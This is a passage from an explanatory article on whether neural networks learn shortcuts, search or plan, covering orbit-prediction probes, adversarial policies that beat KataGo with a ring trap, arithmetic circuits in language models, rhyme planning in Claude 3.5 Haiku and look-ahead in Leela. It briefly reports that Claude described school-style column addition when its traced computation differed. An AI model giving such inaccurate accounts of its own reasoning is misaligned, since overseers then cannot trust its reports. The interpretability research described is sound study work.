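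Liu, Sanborn and colleagues trained new networks on the coordinates as plain numbers, adding noise to the inputs so that the networks would learn to tolerate small errors. They then used probes, small models trained to read a given fact from a network's internal activity. In networks given 100 past positions, the probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect) and the force less well (about 0.9). In networks given only the last two positions, the probes recovered the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9). Two positions are enough for Newton's method, which computes each step from the current state.

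With a long history, the networks seem to have learned Kepler's solution, which is compact and exact for a single planet circling a fixed sun. They also predicted orbits more accurately than the networks with a shorter history. Kepler's solution counts as a shortcut only if the intended solution is Newton's law, which also covers cases where ellipses don't help, such as three stars of similar mass. The two studies also measured different things. A probe can find the force inside a network that does not use it, and Liu, Sanborn and colleagues did not repeat the test of fine-tuning a network on forces and looking for the law behind its answers.

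Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in the board game Othello. They trained several kinds of network on lists of moves, and over 99% of the moves the networks ranked first were legal. When the researchers fine-tuned one kind to output the whole board, the boards it produced were often wrong but still allowed the same legal moves as the true board. It had recovered as much of the board as its original task required. That can still include a lot of information about the board. After fine-tuning on the same examples, a transformer trained on game records judged which colour had more pieces with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for a transformer without that training.

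Another objection is to the words "foundation model" in the title. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* points out that the term normally refers to large models that are trained on a lot of data and can be used for many purposes, whereas this one was trained only on orbits. Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three general models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received the positions from five solar systems, with ten true force values per system, and had to predict the remaining values. The prompt did not say that the values were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, although the models had certainly met Newton's law in their training text, which suggests that they failed to recognise where it applied. Much stronger models have since replaced all three. Vafa told MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* that the study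 tests whether models have moved from prediction to understanding so far, not whether they can.

### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

The Go program KataGo can test whether such failures disappear once a system is good enough, or once it searches. It plays far better than any human, and it combines a network trained by self-play with a tree search that its programmers wrote. The size of the search is measured in visits per move, roughly the number of positions examined. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group by filling all the empty points next to it, known as its liberties.

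Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The opponent could query KataGo's network while planning its moves, and its training took about 14% as much computation as KataGo's. It learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones, which it then surrounded and captured. KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

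The opponent loses to human amateurs, so it must be beating KataGo by exploiting a specific flaw. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the game records and used it without computer help to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games. The method worked even when the bot started with nine extra stones, an enormous advantage.

Later versions of KataGo trained partly on positions with such rings. Tseng and colleagues continued the attacks and also tried two defences of their own. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer. The table gives the win rates of attackers that use the ring. The December 2023 figures are from *Beyond the Board*, in which the research organisation FAR.AI summarises the work.

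| Version attacked | Defence | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | none | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | none | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 0.08% of self-play games start from ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | longer training of this kind | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | longer training of this kind | 65,536 | 27% |
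| KataGo, May 2024 | positions from newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo retrained by Tseng and colleagues | nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | different architecture | 65,536 | 78% |

More search helped KataGo in every comparison, but slowly. Raising the visits from 4,096 to 10 million, a factor of about 2,400, increased its share of wins from 3% to 28%. At 10 million visits, a move takes over an hour on good consumer hardware. Retraining worked against the original attacker, which lost all 50 test games to the May 2023 version of KataGo playing with only 32 visits. But after further training, the attacker was winning again with a slightly different ring. The rows of the table are not a clean measure of progress because the attackers trained for different lengths of time. The newest KataGo network tested dates from May 2024,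 so these results don't show whether current versions have the same weakness.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested that because convolutional networks pass information between neighbouring points, the network might count a group's liberties by adding them up from stone to stone. This works for a chain or a branching group, but around a ring it can count the same liberties repeatedly. The vision transformer result is evidence against convolution being the cause, because transformers can connect distant points directly. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu explains that fights involving rings vary enormously and are rare in self-play, and that what the network learns from ordinary fights doesn't transfer to them well enough. Each attacker finds one or two of the many remaining errors. Similarly, the light-switch networks' counting rule failed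 at counts that were rare in training.

Search is better at fixing errors that show up quickly. Tseng and colleagues found a second weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones because its network doesn't account for a rule against repeating earlier positions. An attacker exploiting this weakness beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 visits, but did much worse against deeper search. Wu notes that the mistake becomes apparent within two or three moves. A ring may take far longer to capture, and KataGo relies on its network both to choose which lines to explore and to score the positions where they end. If the network evaluates the ring as safe, the search will spend little effort exploring the moves that capture it.

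### From wrong answers to mechanisms

We cannot infer from brittle performance that a system does not search. KataGo is a direct optimiser by design, with winning as its objective, yet it makes mistakes that amateurs avoid. Reliable performance does not establish search either, because the noughts-and-crosses table never fails, although it does no search. A failure can, however, rule out a specific hypothesis, such as that the star-and-moon network classifies by shape, or that KataGo has a correct general method for judging whether groups are safe.

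A behavioural test usually leaves several explanations possible. The wrong force laws are compatible with a patchwork of heuristics, with an accurate method based on ellipses, and with a network that represents the relevant quantities but does not use them after a little fine-tuning. The pattern of errors rules out more explanations than the error rate does, especially when two inputs differ in only one respect. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, which completed the ring in one of them. The activity was fairly similar up to layer 25 and then differed strongly in a few places in layer 26. Training against the attack changed the activity in the same places. In this case, the researchers learned from the behavioural test where to look inside the network.

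Failures are also poor evidence about objectives. KataGo's losses to the ring attack do not suggest that it has an objective other than winning. A system with the wrong objective should fail by pursuing that objective skilfully, like the imagined maze agent that finds efficient routes to red objects instead of doors. Training experiments have looked for failures of this kind.

### Testing current models

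Average performance and rare failures respond differently to scale, and the type of scale matters. In a simplified version of the orbit task, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues measured how well a network's tokens captured the positions they stood for. With D training tokens and V possible positions, the unexplained share of the variation was approximately

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of positions required about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. More data helped, though with diminishing returns at the scale of the original study. Widening the representation beyond about eight numbers per token hardly helped. In Go, more self-play made KataGo stronger but did not remove the ring weakness. Targeted training removed particular versions of it.

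The usual altered-problem test for a language model changes a familiar question so that the remembered answer becomes wrong. In a well-known puzzle, a farmer must ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds only one of them at a time. If the question says that the boat holds all three, one crossing is enough, and a model that still lists the usual seven has matched the wording of the original puzzle. A correct answer is weaker evidence, since the altered puzzle may also have been in the training data. Models that write out their reasoning before answering need separate tests, because they have more computation available for each answer.

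In a newer method, an algorithm chooses the difficult cases. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) applies it to networks that have learned chess from lists of moves. An adversary plays legal moves and tries to provoke an illegal reply. One version chooses the move after which the network gives the highest probability to some illegal continuation. Another uses a probe that reads the board from the network's internal activity and chooses the move that makes this reading least accurate. If the second adversary provokes more illegal replies than random legal moves do, that is some evidence that the network uses its internal board when it chooses a move. Random test games would seldom reach the positions these adversaries find, so a network could have a nearly perfect average score and still make many of these errors.

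Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks the field's tests are generally too weak to support the conclusions people draw from them. In *On the Science of “Alien Intelligences”*, a talk at the NeurIPS conference in December 2025, she argued that AI systems outscore people on many benchmarks of humanlike abilities but struggle, in ways people don't, with real tasks that need those abilities. She thinks this gap exists partly because researchers neglect sound experimental method. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) reports her proposal to borrow methods from psychologists who study babies and animals, which, like AI systems, cannot explain their answers.

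Mitchell's cautionary example is a horse from the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The horse was responding to small unconscious movements of the people around it, and it failed when the questioner did not know the answer. More sums from questioners who knew the answers would not have revealed this, because the cue would have been present every time. *Six principles for evaluating cognitive capabilities in AI models* (2026) sets out Mitchell's recommendations.

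Others doubt that human cognition is the right standard. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from CHIA, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, describes an article in *Science* that argues against measuring AI by whether it can imitate, match or replace a person. This objection applies to part of Mitchell's case, though the article is not a reply to her. A system could make mistakes no person would make and still be more reliable than people at a given job, and such mistakes alone do not show that it uses a shortcut.

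This objection does not undermine her argument for controls, because removing the questioner's cues is a fair test of any system, humanlike or not. The need for such controls depends on the claim. A computer-checked mathematical proof is correct however the model found it, even if the model used a hidden cue. Controls are needed when someone uses good answers on one set of problems to predict performance on a different set, such as using KataGo's wins against professionals to predict how it would handle a ring.

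## How language models do arithmetic and plan ahead

Researchers can also look inside a network for the mechanism it uses. They often study arithmetic in language models this way because answers are easy to check and there are several known ways to reach them. A model might remember sums from its training text, apply rules of thumb, or carry out a general method. None of these involves a search, because addition has a direct procedure. Studying arithmetic can therefore show whether a model learned a shortcut or the intended computation, but not whether it compares options. A study of how a model writes rhymes provides better evidence on that.

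### Reading a network's activity and changing it

Researchers can train probes on a language model's activity, as Liu, Sanborn and colleagues did with networks that predict orbits. For example, a probe might predict the answer to a sum from one layer's output for one token. Even if the probe succeeds, the network may not use the answer at that point. Failure is also inconclusive, because the answer may be there in a form too complicated for the probe to detect.

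Activation patching tests whether the network uses what a component carries. The researcher runs the network on one prompt and stores the activity of, say, one layer. While the network processes a second prompt, the researcher overwrites the same layer's activity with the stored version and sees how the output changes. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, patched activity from sums such as 21 + 17 into sums such as 226 − 68. With r for the original answer (158) and r′ for the answer to the other sum (38), they measured the effect as

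E = ½ [ (P\*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r)) / P\*(r) ]

where P and P\* are the model's probabilities before and after the patch. If the patch halves the probability of 158 from 0.8 to 0.4 and doubles that of 38 from 0.01 to 0.02, then E = 1.

A related method, ablation, replaces a component's activity with zero or with its average over many prompts. Both methods can show that a component matters for the prompts tested, but not what rule it applies. They can also miss a component if another one does the same thing.

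### A bag of rules for sums

Nikankin and colleagues studied four language models with openly available parameters: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. GPT-J has 6 billion parameters, and the other names include the model's size in billions. Each prompt had two numbers between 0 and 300, one of the four basic operations and an equals sign. To find the circuit, the subset of components that does the task, the researchers used only problems that the model answered correctly with a single token.

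In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operation to the position of the equals sign. Six heads were enough for addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication needed 20. The MLPs in the second half of the network then produce the answer. A probe could read the answer accurately only at that last position and only from layer 16 onwards. The model kept 96% of its performance, measured by how strongly it favoured the right answer, when everything outside this circuit was replaced with its average activity.

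An MLP computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called neurons, but the circuit needed only about 200 per layer (1.5%) for good arithmetic. For each operation, the researchers compared the 3,200 most important neurons with a list of simple rules and matched 91% of them to at least one. For example, one neuron in layer 24 is highly active on subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and its activity raises the scores of the right answers. Other neurons respond when a number or the answer leaves a certain remainder after division, when its digits fit a pattern, or when the two numbers are equal.

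A neuron can respond to the size of an answer before the model has worked the answer out, because the rough sizes of the two numbers are enough. A number in the 220s minus a number in the 60s always lies between 151 and 169, so the range rule applies to 226 − 68. The last digits, 6 and 8, show that the answer ends in 8. Dividing by 3 leaves a remainder of 1 for 226 and 2 for 68, so the answer must leave 2 (1 − 2 = −1, which is equivalent to 2 when dividing by 3). The range rule is the neuron just described, and the other two rules illustrate types on the researchers' list. Suppose each rule adds one point to every answer it fits.

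| Rule | 148 | 156 | 158 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is between 150 and 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer ends in 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Only 158 scores three points. The model has many more rules than this, and they are less tidy. Some affect the answer more than others, and a neuron may respond to most even numbers but not all.

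To test whether the rules produce the answers, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons matched to one rule at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on sums that fitted the rule, and by less on other sums. The drop is only partial because several rules support each answer. In the table, deleting any one row leaves 158 tied for first place with a few other numbers. Switching off neurons from several rules that fitted the same sum reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons whose rules did not fit it. These experiments are stronger evidence than the 91% match, because people chose the list of rules after looking at the neurons.

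Sums that Llama3-8B got wrong had more matching neurons on average than sums it got right, so the errors were not due to a lack of rules. But the neurons' total support for the correct answer was slightly lower in the sums it got wrong.

The researchers also examined versions of Pythia saved during training, from step 23,000 (the earliest with good arithmetic) to step 143,000. The final rules appeared gradually. At each stage, rules that lasted to the end of training made up about 79% of the rules' total contribution, and removing the rules that fitted a sum always ruined the answer. The researchers therefore found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier method. But the finished Pythia model gets only 30% of the additions and 4% of the subtractions right, compared with 97% and 96% for Llama3-8B, so its history may not be typical of models that are good at arithmetic.

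Llama3-70B seems to use the same kind of mechanism as the smaller Llama3-8B. It gets 99% of multiplications right, compared with 84% for Llama3-8B, but only 73% of divisions, compared with 92%. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that its size and modern training may have given it a more sophisticated set of rules.

### Addition as rotation

Small networks trained only on arithmetic can learn a much neater method. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the complete method that small transformers learned for modular addition, in which totals wrap around as on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 6 = 2. One can calculate this by adding the angles of 8 and 6, which are 240° and 180°. The sum is 420°, or one full turn plus 60°, which is the position of 2.

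The network does this with sines and cosines. If the two numbers have angles u and v, it can find the combined angle from identities such as

cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v

The network then gives each possible answer, with angle w, a score proportional to cos(u + v − w), which is highest when w matches u + v. On a single circle, neighbouring numbers get similar scores, so the network repeats the calculation at several frequencies, on which different numbers are neighbours, and adds the scores. This method gives the correct answer for every pair of numbers, including pairs not seen in training.

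These networks first memorised the training sums and only much later began to get new ones right, a delayed improvement known as grokking. Nanda and colleagues found that the change was less sudden than it looked, because the rotation method developed gradually in the parameters while the network still relied on memorised answers, which faded afterwards. Training replaced one solution with another in these networks, unlike in Pythia.

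The same approach later explained how networks do modular multiplication. Earlier analyses had found a confusing mixture of all frequencies in these networks. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the confusion to the use of a mathematical tool suited to addition, and shows that the networks turn multiplication into addition using discrete logarithms. For example, on a clock with 7 hours, 2 is 3² (since 9 wraps round to 2) and 4 is 3⁴. Adding the exponents gives 3⁶, which is 1, and 2 × 4 = 8 also wraps round to 1. A mechanism that looks like a jumble of rules may therefore be a simple method analyzed with the wrong tool. But small networks don't all learn the same method for a given task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts earlier work in which different training settings led to different circuits.

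General language models also show evidence of rotation. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied Llama 3.1-8B and two of the models that Nikankin and colleagues had used, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. They modelled each number from 0 to 99 as a position on a line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. The number 17, for instance, sits at 1 on the first circle, 2 on the second, 7 on the third and 17 on the last. Patching in activity rebuilt from this nine-value description had most of the effect of patching in the real activity (7.2 against 8.3 on their scale). In GPT-J, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the circles for the total, and later MLPs convert them into an answer.

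However, they could not isolate the step where the model combines the two numbers' circles, and they say rotation may be only one of several methods the models use. The evidence for rotation was weaker in Llama than in the other two models.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found part of how Llama 3.1-8B does arithmetic. When asked which month comes six months after August, the model adds 8 and 6 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February, rather than going round a circle of 12 months. A group of 28 neurons, about 0.2% of one layer's MLP, helps to compute such totals for numbers, weekdays and months. The model represents the total as positions on several circles, with separate clusters of these neurons for different circles. The researchers changed the model's answers by moving the total around the circles. Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the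 work, notes in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* that this required activity many times stronger than normal. The experiment therefore shows that these neurons can control the answer, but it is weaker evidence about how much the model normally relies on them.

### Rules and algorithms

A third description comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that the AI company Anthropic released in 2024, adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the total at about 92. A parallel path uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the total ends in 5. The model combines the two results and answers 95. When asked how it did this, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. A model's account of its own method is therefore not reliable evidence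 of what it computed.

These three descriptions overlap more than they seem to. A neuron that is active when the answer leaves remainder 2 after division by 5 is one of Nikankin and colleagues' heuristics, and it also marks a position on Kantamneni and Tegmark's circle of 5. An estimate combined with the right last digit gives the exact answer if the estimate is less than 5 away from the true total, because only one number in that range has that last digit. A set of rules that covered every size and every last digit without errors would be a correct algorithm for addition.

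Column addition is a general method that handles numbers of any length by repeating one small step, whereas a rule for answers between 150 and 180 does not apply to 15,158. Fixed-depth transformers can in principle even multiply long numbers, so network depth does not rule out a general method. The way a model receives numbers may matter more. The Llama models receive 226 as one token rather than as separate digits, and Nikankin and colleagues say that models with a token for each digit might work differently. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) gives a competing account in which language models have separate circuits for each digit position.

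*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1-8B answered all of the month questions correctly when the total was at most 12, but only 36.3% when totals ran up to 96. Additional training on the task made the circles for the total sharper, so imprecise addition was probably part of the problem. Using the same addition mechanism for several subjects looks more like an algorithm than a list of memorised facts, but the mechanism became unreliable outside a narrow range.

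Another test is whether a model uses the same rules when the same calculation is presented differently. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama models calculations as symbols, as word problems and as Python code. The format greatly affected accuracy. Llama-3-8B got 75% of multiplications right as symbols, 97% as code and 65% as word problems. Yet many of the most important neurons were the same in all three formats. The researchers then took calculations that a model got right in one format but wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B.

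| Operation | Failed symbolic sums corrected with activity from word problems | Neurons with exactly the same rule types in all three formats | Average overlap in rule types between two formats (1 = identical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | over 97% | 53.9% | 0.83 |
| Subtraction | over 97% | 23.5% | 0.73 |
| Multiplication | 80–85% | 20.1% | 0.76 |
| Division | about 90% | 24.8% | 0.67 |

Copying the activity of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost nothing. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats share a circuit and that failures come from its being in the wrong state. The shared circuit is well supported, at least for the final stage of the calculation, although the rule types matched exactly for only 30.6% of the neurons on average. That is a strict measure for neurons that can each follow several rules. The evidence for their explanation of failures is weaker, because these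 neurons sit in the late layers that produce the answer. Copying their activity may just insert the correct answer into the failed run, in which case the original mistake could have happened earlier, when the model read the problem.

According to *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), researchers still lack a unified understanding of how language models do arithmetic. The models in these studies are also far weaker than the best current models.

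### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Lindsey and colleagues also found cases where Claude 3.5 Haiku prepared words well before writing them. Their method replaces the model's MLP neurons with about 30 million "features", units that often correspond to a recognisable idea such as Texas or rabbits. The replacement imitates the original model imperfectly, so they use it to form hypotheses, which they then test by changing activity in the original.

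When Claude completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas become active and lead to the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced those features with ones for California, the model answered Sacramento. They also found that the model uses a more direct association between Dallas and Austin alongside the two-step route, so one answer can come from both a shortcut and a longer inference.

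In the rhyming study, Claude was given a first line ending in "grab it" and completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected it to improvise until the last word and only then look for one that rhymed and made sense.

The researchers then changed the model's activity at the line break. Suppressing "rabbit" pushed the model towards ending the line with "habit" and changed the words before it. When they suppressed both words and added a feature for "green", the line was likely to end in "green". The same change had no effect when made at any other token. In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. It usually built a suitable line around the new word. In a poem about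 moonlight, injecting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

This is clear evidence of look-ahead, an internal representation of future steps that influences the present choice. It also shows that a model trained to predict the next word can consider later words. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports planning circuits in other language models similar to those in Claude. But Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tool missed some or because the model does not always plan. Their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their examples as proof that a mechanism exists, but do not claim that it is typical.

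Whether the model searches is less certain. It has at least two candidate words active at once, and the need for a rhyme helps select them, but the study does not show it composing several complete lines and comparing them.

The planned word also differs greatly from a lasting objective, because it comes from the prompt and applies to only one line. When the researchers substituted another word, the model usually wrote towards that one. In this respect the model resembles the board-game planner of Collins and colleagues, which pursues whatever goal the rules provide. To show a lasting objective, researchers would have to find the same target guiding different kinds of behaviour across many unrelated prompts.

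Ordinary training can explain this kind of planning without any such objective. A LessWrong post, *tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, calls it "very, very small scale planning" and points out that training on text prediction already rewards it. A model chooses between "a" and "an" more accurately if it has already selected "astronomer" as the next word. Selecting a rhyme in advance likewise makes the words before it easier to predict.

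### Whether heuristics are all there is

Some people generalise from findings like those on arithmetic to everything that neural networks do. For example, *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* defines a heuristic as a simple, local, understandable function that a network learned from its training data, such as a lookup or a logical "and". Each layer contains many heuristics, and later layers use their outputs. The post claims that this is a useful description of all neural network computation, and that networks handle new situations by combining heuristics in new ways. It also claims, less confidently, that learning and combining more heuristics is enough to reach AGI and beyond.

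The post quotes a related view from the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who wrote that systems trained by reinforcement learning look like "a grab bag of heuristics". He expected these heuristics to become more general as systems improved, but not to separate naturally into an objective, a model of the world and a search. A later version of the post adds that AI systems could be very useful economically while remaining incoherent in other ways, and that if progress comes from accumulating heuristics, there is less reason to expect sudden jumps in ability.

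One objection to the heuristics hypothesis is that simple parts can combine to perform complex computations, including search. Stockfish searches through millions of positions on a processor made of logic gates, each of which performs a trivial operation. The attention heads in Ma and Sojoudi's transformer are nearly as simple, but together they search a graph. The heuristics post allows that models may search or plan using heuristics as building blocks, and that any computation can be broken down into a large enough bag of heuristics. On this reading, the hypothesis cannot be used to determine whether a system is an optimiser, because it is compatible with both answers.

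The author replies that the hypothesis still makes one testable claim, that people will be able to understand the pieces. He or she guesses that a single forward pass might need between a thousand and a million of them, and acknowledges that the existing evidence for this claim is biased because simple rules are easier to find than complicated structures.

The claim that language models use heuristics would be more informative if "heuristic" meant only rules fitted to particular cases, because the claim would then predict failures. If Llama's rules for addition cover only certain ranges, someone who has catalogued them should be able to predict which sums it will get wrong. Nikankin and colleagues used the rules they found to identify neurons whose removal would damage a particular answer, but the number of rules that fitted a sum did not show whether the intact model would get it right.

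## How game-playing networks choose moves

In a board game or puzzle, the best sequence of moves can be many steps long, and a separate program can compute it. Researchers can then look inside a network for signs of those future moves. In many game programs, they can also turn off the hand-written search and measure how well the network plays alone.

### Chess strength without search

Ruoss and colleagues took 10 million chess games from the website Lichess and had the engine Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds evaluating every legal move in every position. This gave 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning after a move. They then trained networks with 9, 136 and 270 million parameters to predict these estimates.

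The table gives results from a tournament between these networks and other programs. Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source program built on the same principles as AlphaZero. The ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player rated d points below an opponent should score on average

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

points per game, with half a point for a draw. A puzzle counts as solved only if every move of the solution is right, and only 1.3% of the puzzle positions were in the training data.

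| Player | Rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues, 9 million parameters | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Ruoss and colleagues, 136 million parameters | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Ruoss and colleagues, 270 million parameters | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy network alone | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations per move | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy network alone | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, 400 simulations per move | 2858 | 99.6% |
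| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |

The largest network is rated 412 Elo points below the version of Stockfish that labelled its training data, so it should score about 8.5 points in 100 games between them. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs there.

Larger networks and more training data both improved play, though the gains from size diminished. Going from 9 to 136 million parameters added 234 points, and doubling that added another 40. Larger networks began to overfit when trained on only 10,000 games, but not when trained on 100,000. Ruoss and colleagues also varied the number of layers while keeping the parameter count fixed, since more layers could allow more steps of a learned search. Small networks solved 55% of puzzles with two layers, 81% with 16 and 80% with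 32. The researchers do not know whether further scaling would close the gap to Stockfish.

These networks can fail to finish games they are winning. In the training data, every forced checkmate has the same value, 100%, however many moves it takes, so several moves can share the top score. In one game, the network chose a move leading to checkmate in five moves when checkmate in three was available. It also has no record of its earlier moves, so it may keep switching between winning plans and never deliver checkmate, even though each move preserves the win. To avoid this, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose whenever the top five moves all had a winning chance above 99%. The ratings therefore include some help from search at the end of games.

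The network in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) reached similar strength to the 270-million-parameter network with about a thirtieth of the computation. It has 243 million parameters, chooses a move in one forward pass, and was rated 2347 on the same scale. Most of the reduction in computation comes from running once per position instead of once for each of about 20 legal moves. The rest comes from a design better suited to the chessboard, where a bishop's square may have more to do with a distant square on the same diagonal than with the one beside it. In a small version of the network, this design improved move prediction by a larger amount than doubling the number of parameters would have.

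A network without search can evaluate some positions more accurately than a deep search. In one drawn game between Leela and Stockfish, Leela built a fortress, an arrangement that a stronger opponent cannot break through. After examining 11 billion positions, Stockfish still evaluated its own position as almost certainly winning. Without searching, Monroe and Chalmers' network gave a draw a 76% probability and rated the only move that held the draw far above the others.

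### How search trains the network

AlphaZero learned chess through a loop in which search improves the network and the improved network guides the next search. The network takes a position and outputs a probability P(a) for each move a, together with an estimate v of the game's result. Before each move of a training game, the program runs several hundred simulations. Each one starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the largest value of

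Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Here Q(a) is the average estimate of the positions reached through a, N(a) is the number of earlier simulations that followed a, N is the total for all moves, and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have led to positions with high estimates. The second favours moves that the network gives a high probability and the search has seldom tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the program updates the averages along the path that led there.

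The moves with the most visits are the search's recommendation. After the game, gradient descent trains the network to predict the share of visits, π(a) = N(a)/N, and the final result z, by reducing

(z − v)² − Σ_a π(a) log P(a)

Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The search finds that the third wins a piece, and after 400 simulations it has visited the moves 120, 40 and 240 times. The network's new training targets are the shares of visits: 30%, 10% and 60%. In similar positions, the updated network will tend to propose the third move immediately, and the next search can use its simulations to look further along that line.

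Training repeats amortised optimisation many times, teaching the network to predict the results of search, but the network still plays better when search is added. In the tournament, 400 simulations of search raised the rating of AlphaZero's policy network by 693 points and Leela's by 566. Monroe and Chalmers's network also depends on earlier search, because it learned from 500 million games in which an older Leela network had searched about 600 positions per move.

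The training loss depends only on a network's outputs, so the network could reduce it by recognising patterns or by looking ahead within its layers. Researchers have to examine the network's internal activity to tell which it learned.

### Future moves inside Leela

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela's policy network with search switched off. The version they used is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It has one token for each of the 64 squares, so they could look for information about a move in the tokens for the squares involved.

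The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles that have one winning first move and a known best continuation of at least three moves, counting each side's move separately. They removed puzzles that a weaker network could solve, because simple heuristics might be enough to solve them. They also removed puzzles that Leela, the network they were studying, got wrong, because it might have been representing a different line. This left 22,500 puzzles. In one of them, White puts a knight on g6, a pawn has to capture it, and a rook gives checkmate on h4.

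For activation patching, the researchers made a small change to each position, such as moving one piece. They chose changes that greatly affected Leela's output but hardly affected the weaker network's, so that the experiment would target abilities that Leela had and the weaker network lacked. They then ran Leela on the original position and replaced its activations with those from the altered position, one square and one layer at a time.

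In the middle layers, the square where the third move would land was unusually important. Patching it in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the most important of 61 other squares, which excluded the first move's landing square and the altered square, reduced the log odds by only 0.55.

One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting this connection to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 connections together. Another 78 of the network's 360 heads follow the movements of knights, bishops or rooks. When Jenner and colleagues blocked the heads for the piece making the third move from passing on information from its landing square, the log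 odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested. These heads therefore probably help work out what the piece would do after landing there.

They also trained a probe to predict which square the third move lands on, given the square the first move lands on. Applied after layer 12, the probe was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random parameters.

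The results are strongest in puzzles where the opponent replies on the square where the first move landed, usually by capturing a sacrificed piece. These make up 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before the selection. The queen sacrifice on g8, followed by the rook's capture and the knight's checkmate on f7, is one example. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

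### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to lines of five and seven moves. Probes found the landing squares of later moves less often, but even for the seventh move they did better than on a random network. The head in layer 12 also carried information back from the fifth move. It mattered most when the opponent captured on the square where a piece had just landed. It also mattered more in lines that ended in checkmate, while another head in that layer mattered more in lines that didn't. The same arrangement of squares had similar effects whether it occurred early or late in the line, so Leela seems to reuse some mechanisms at different distances.

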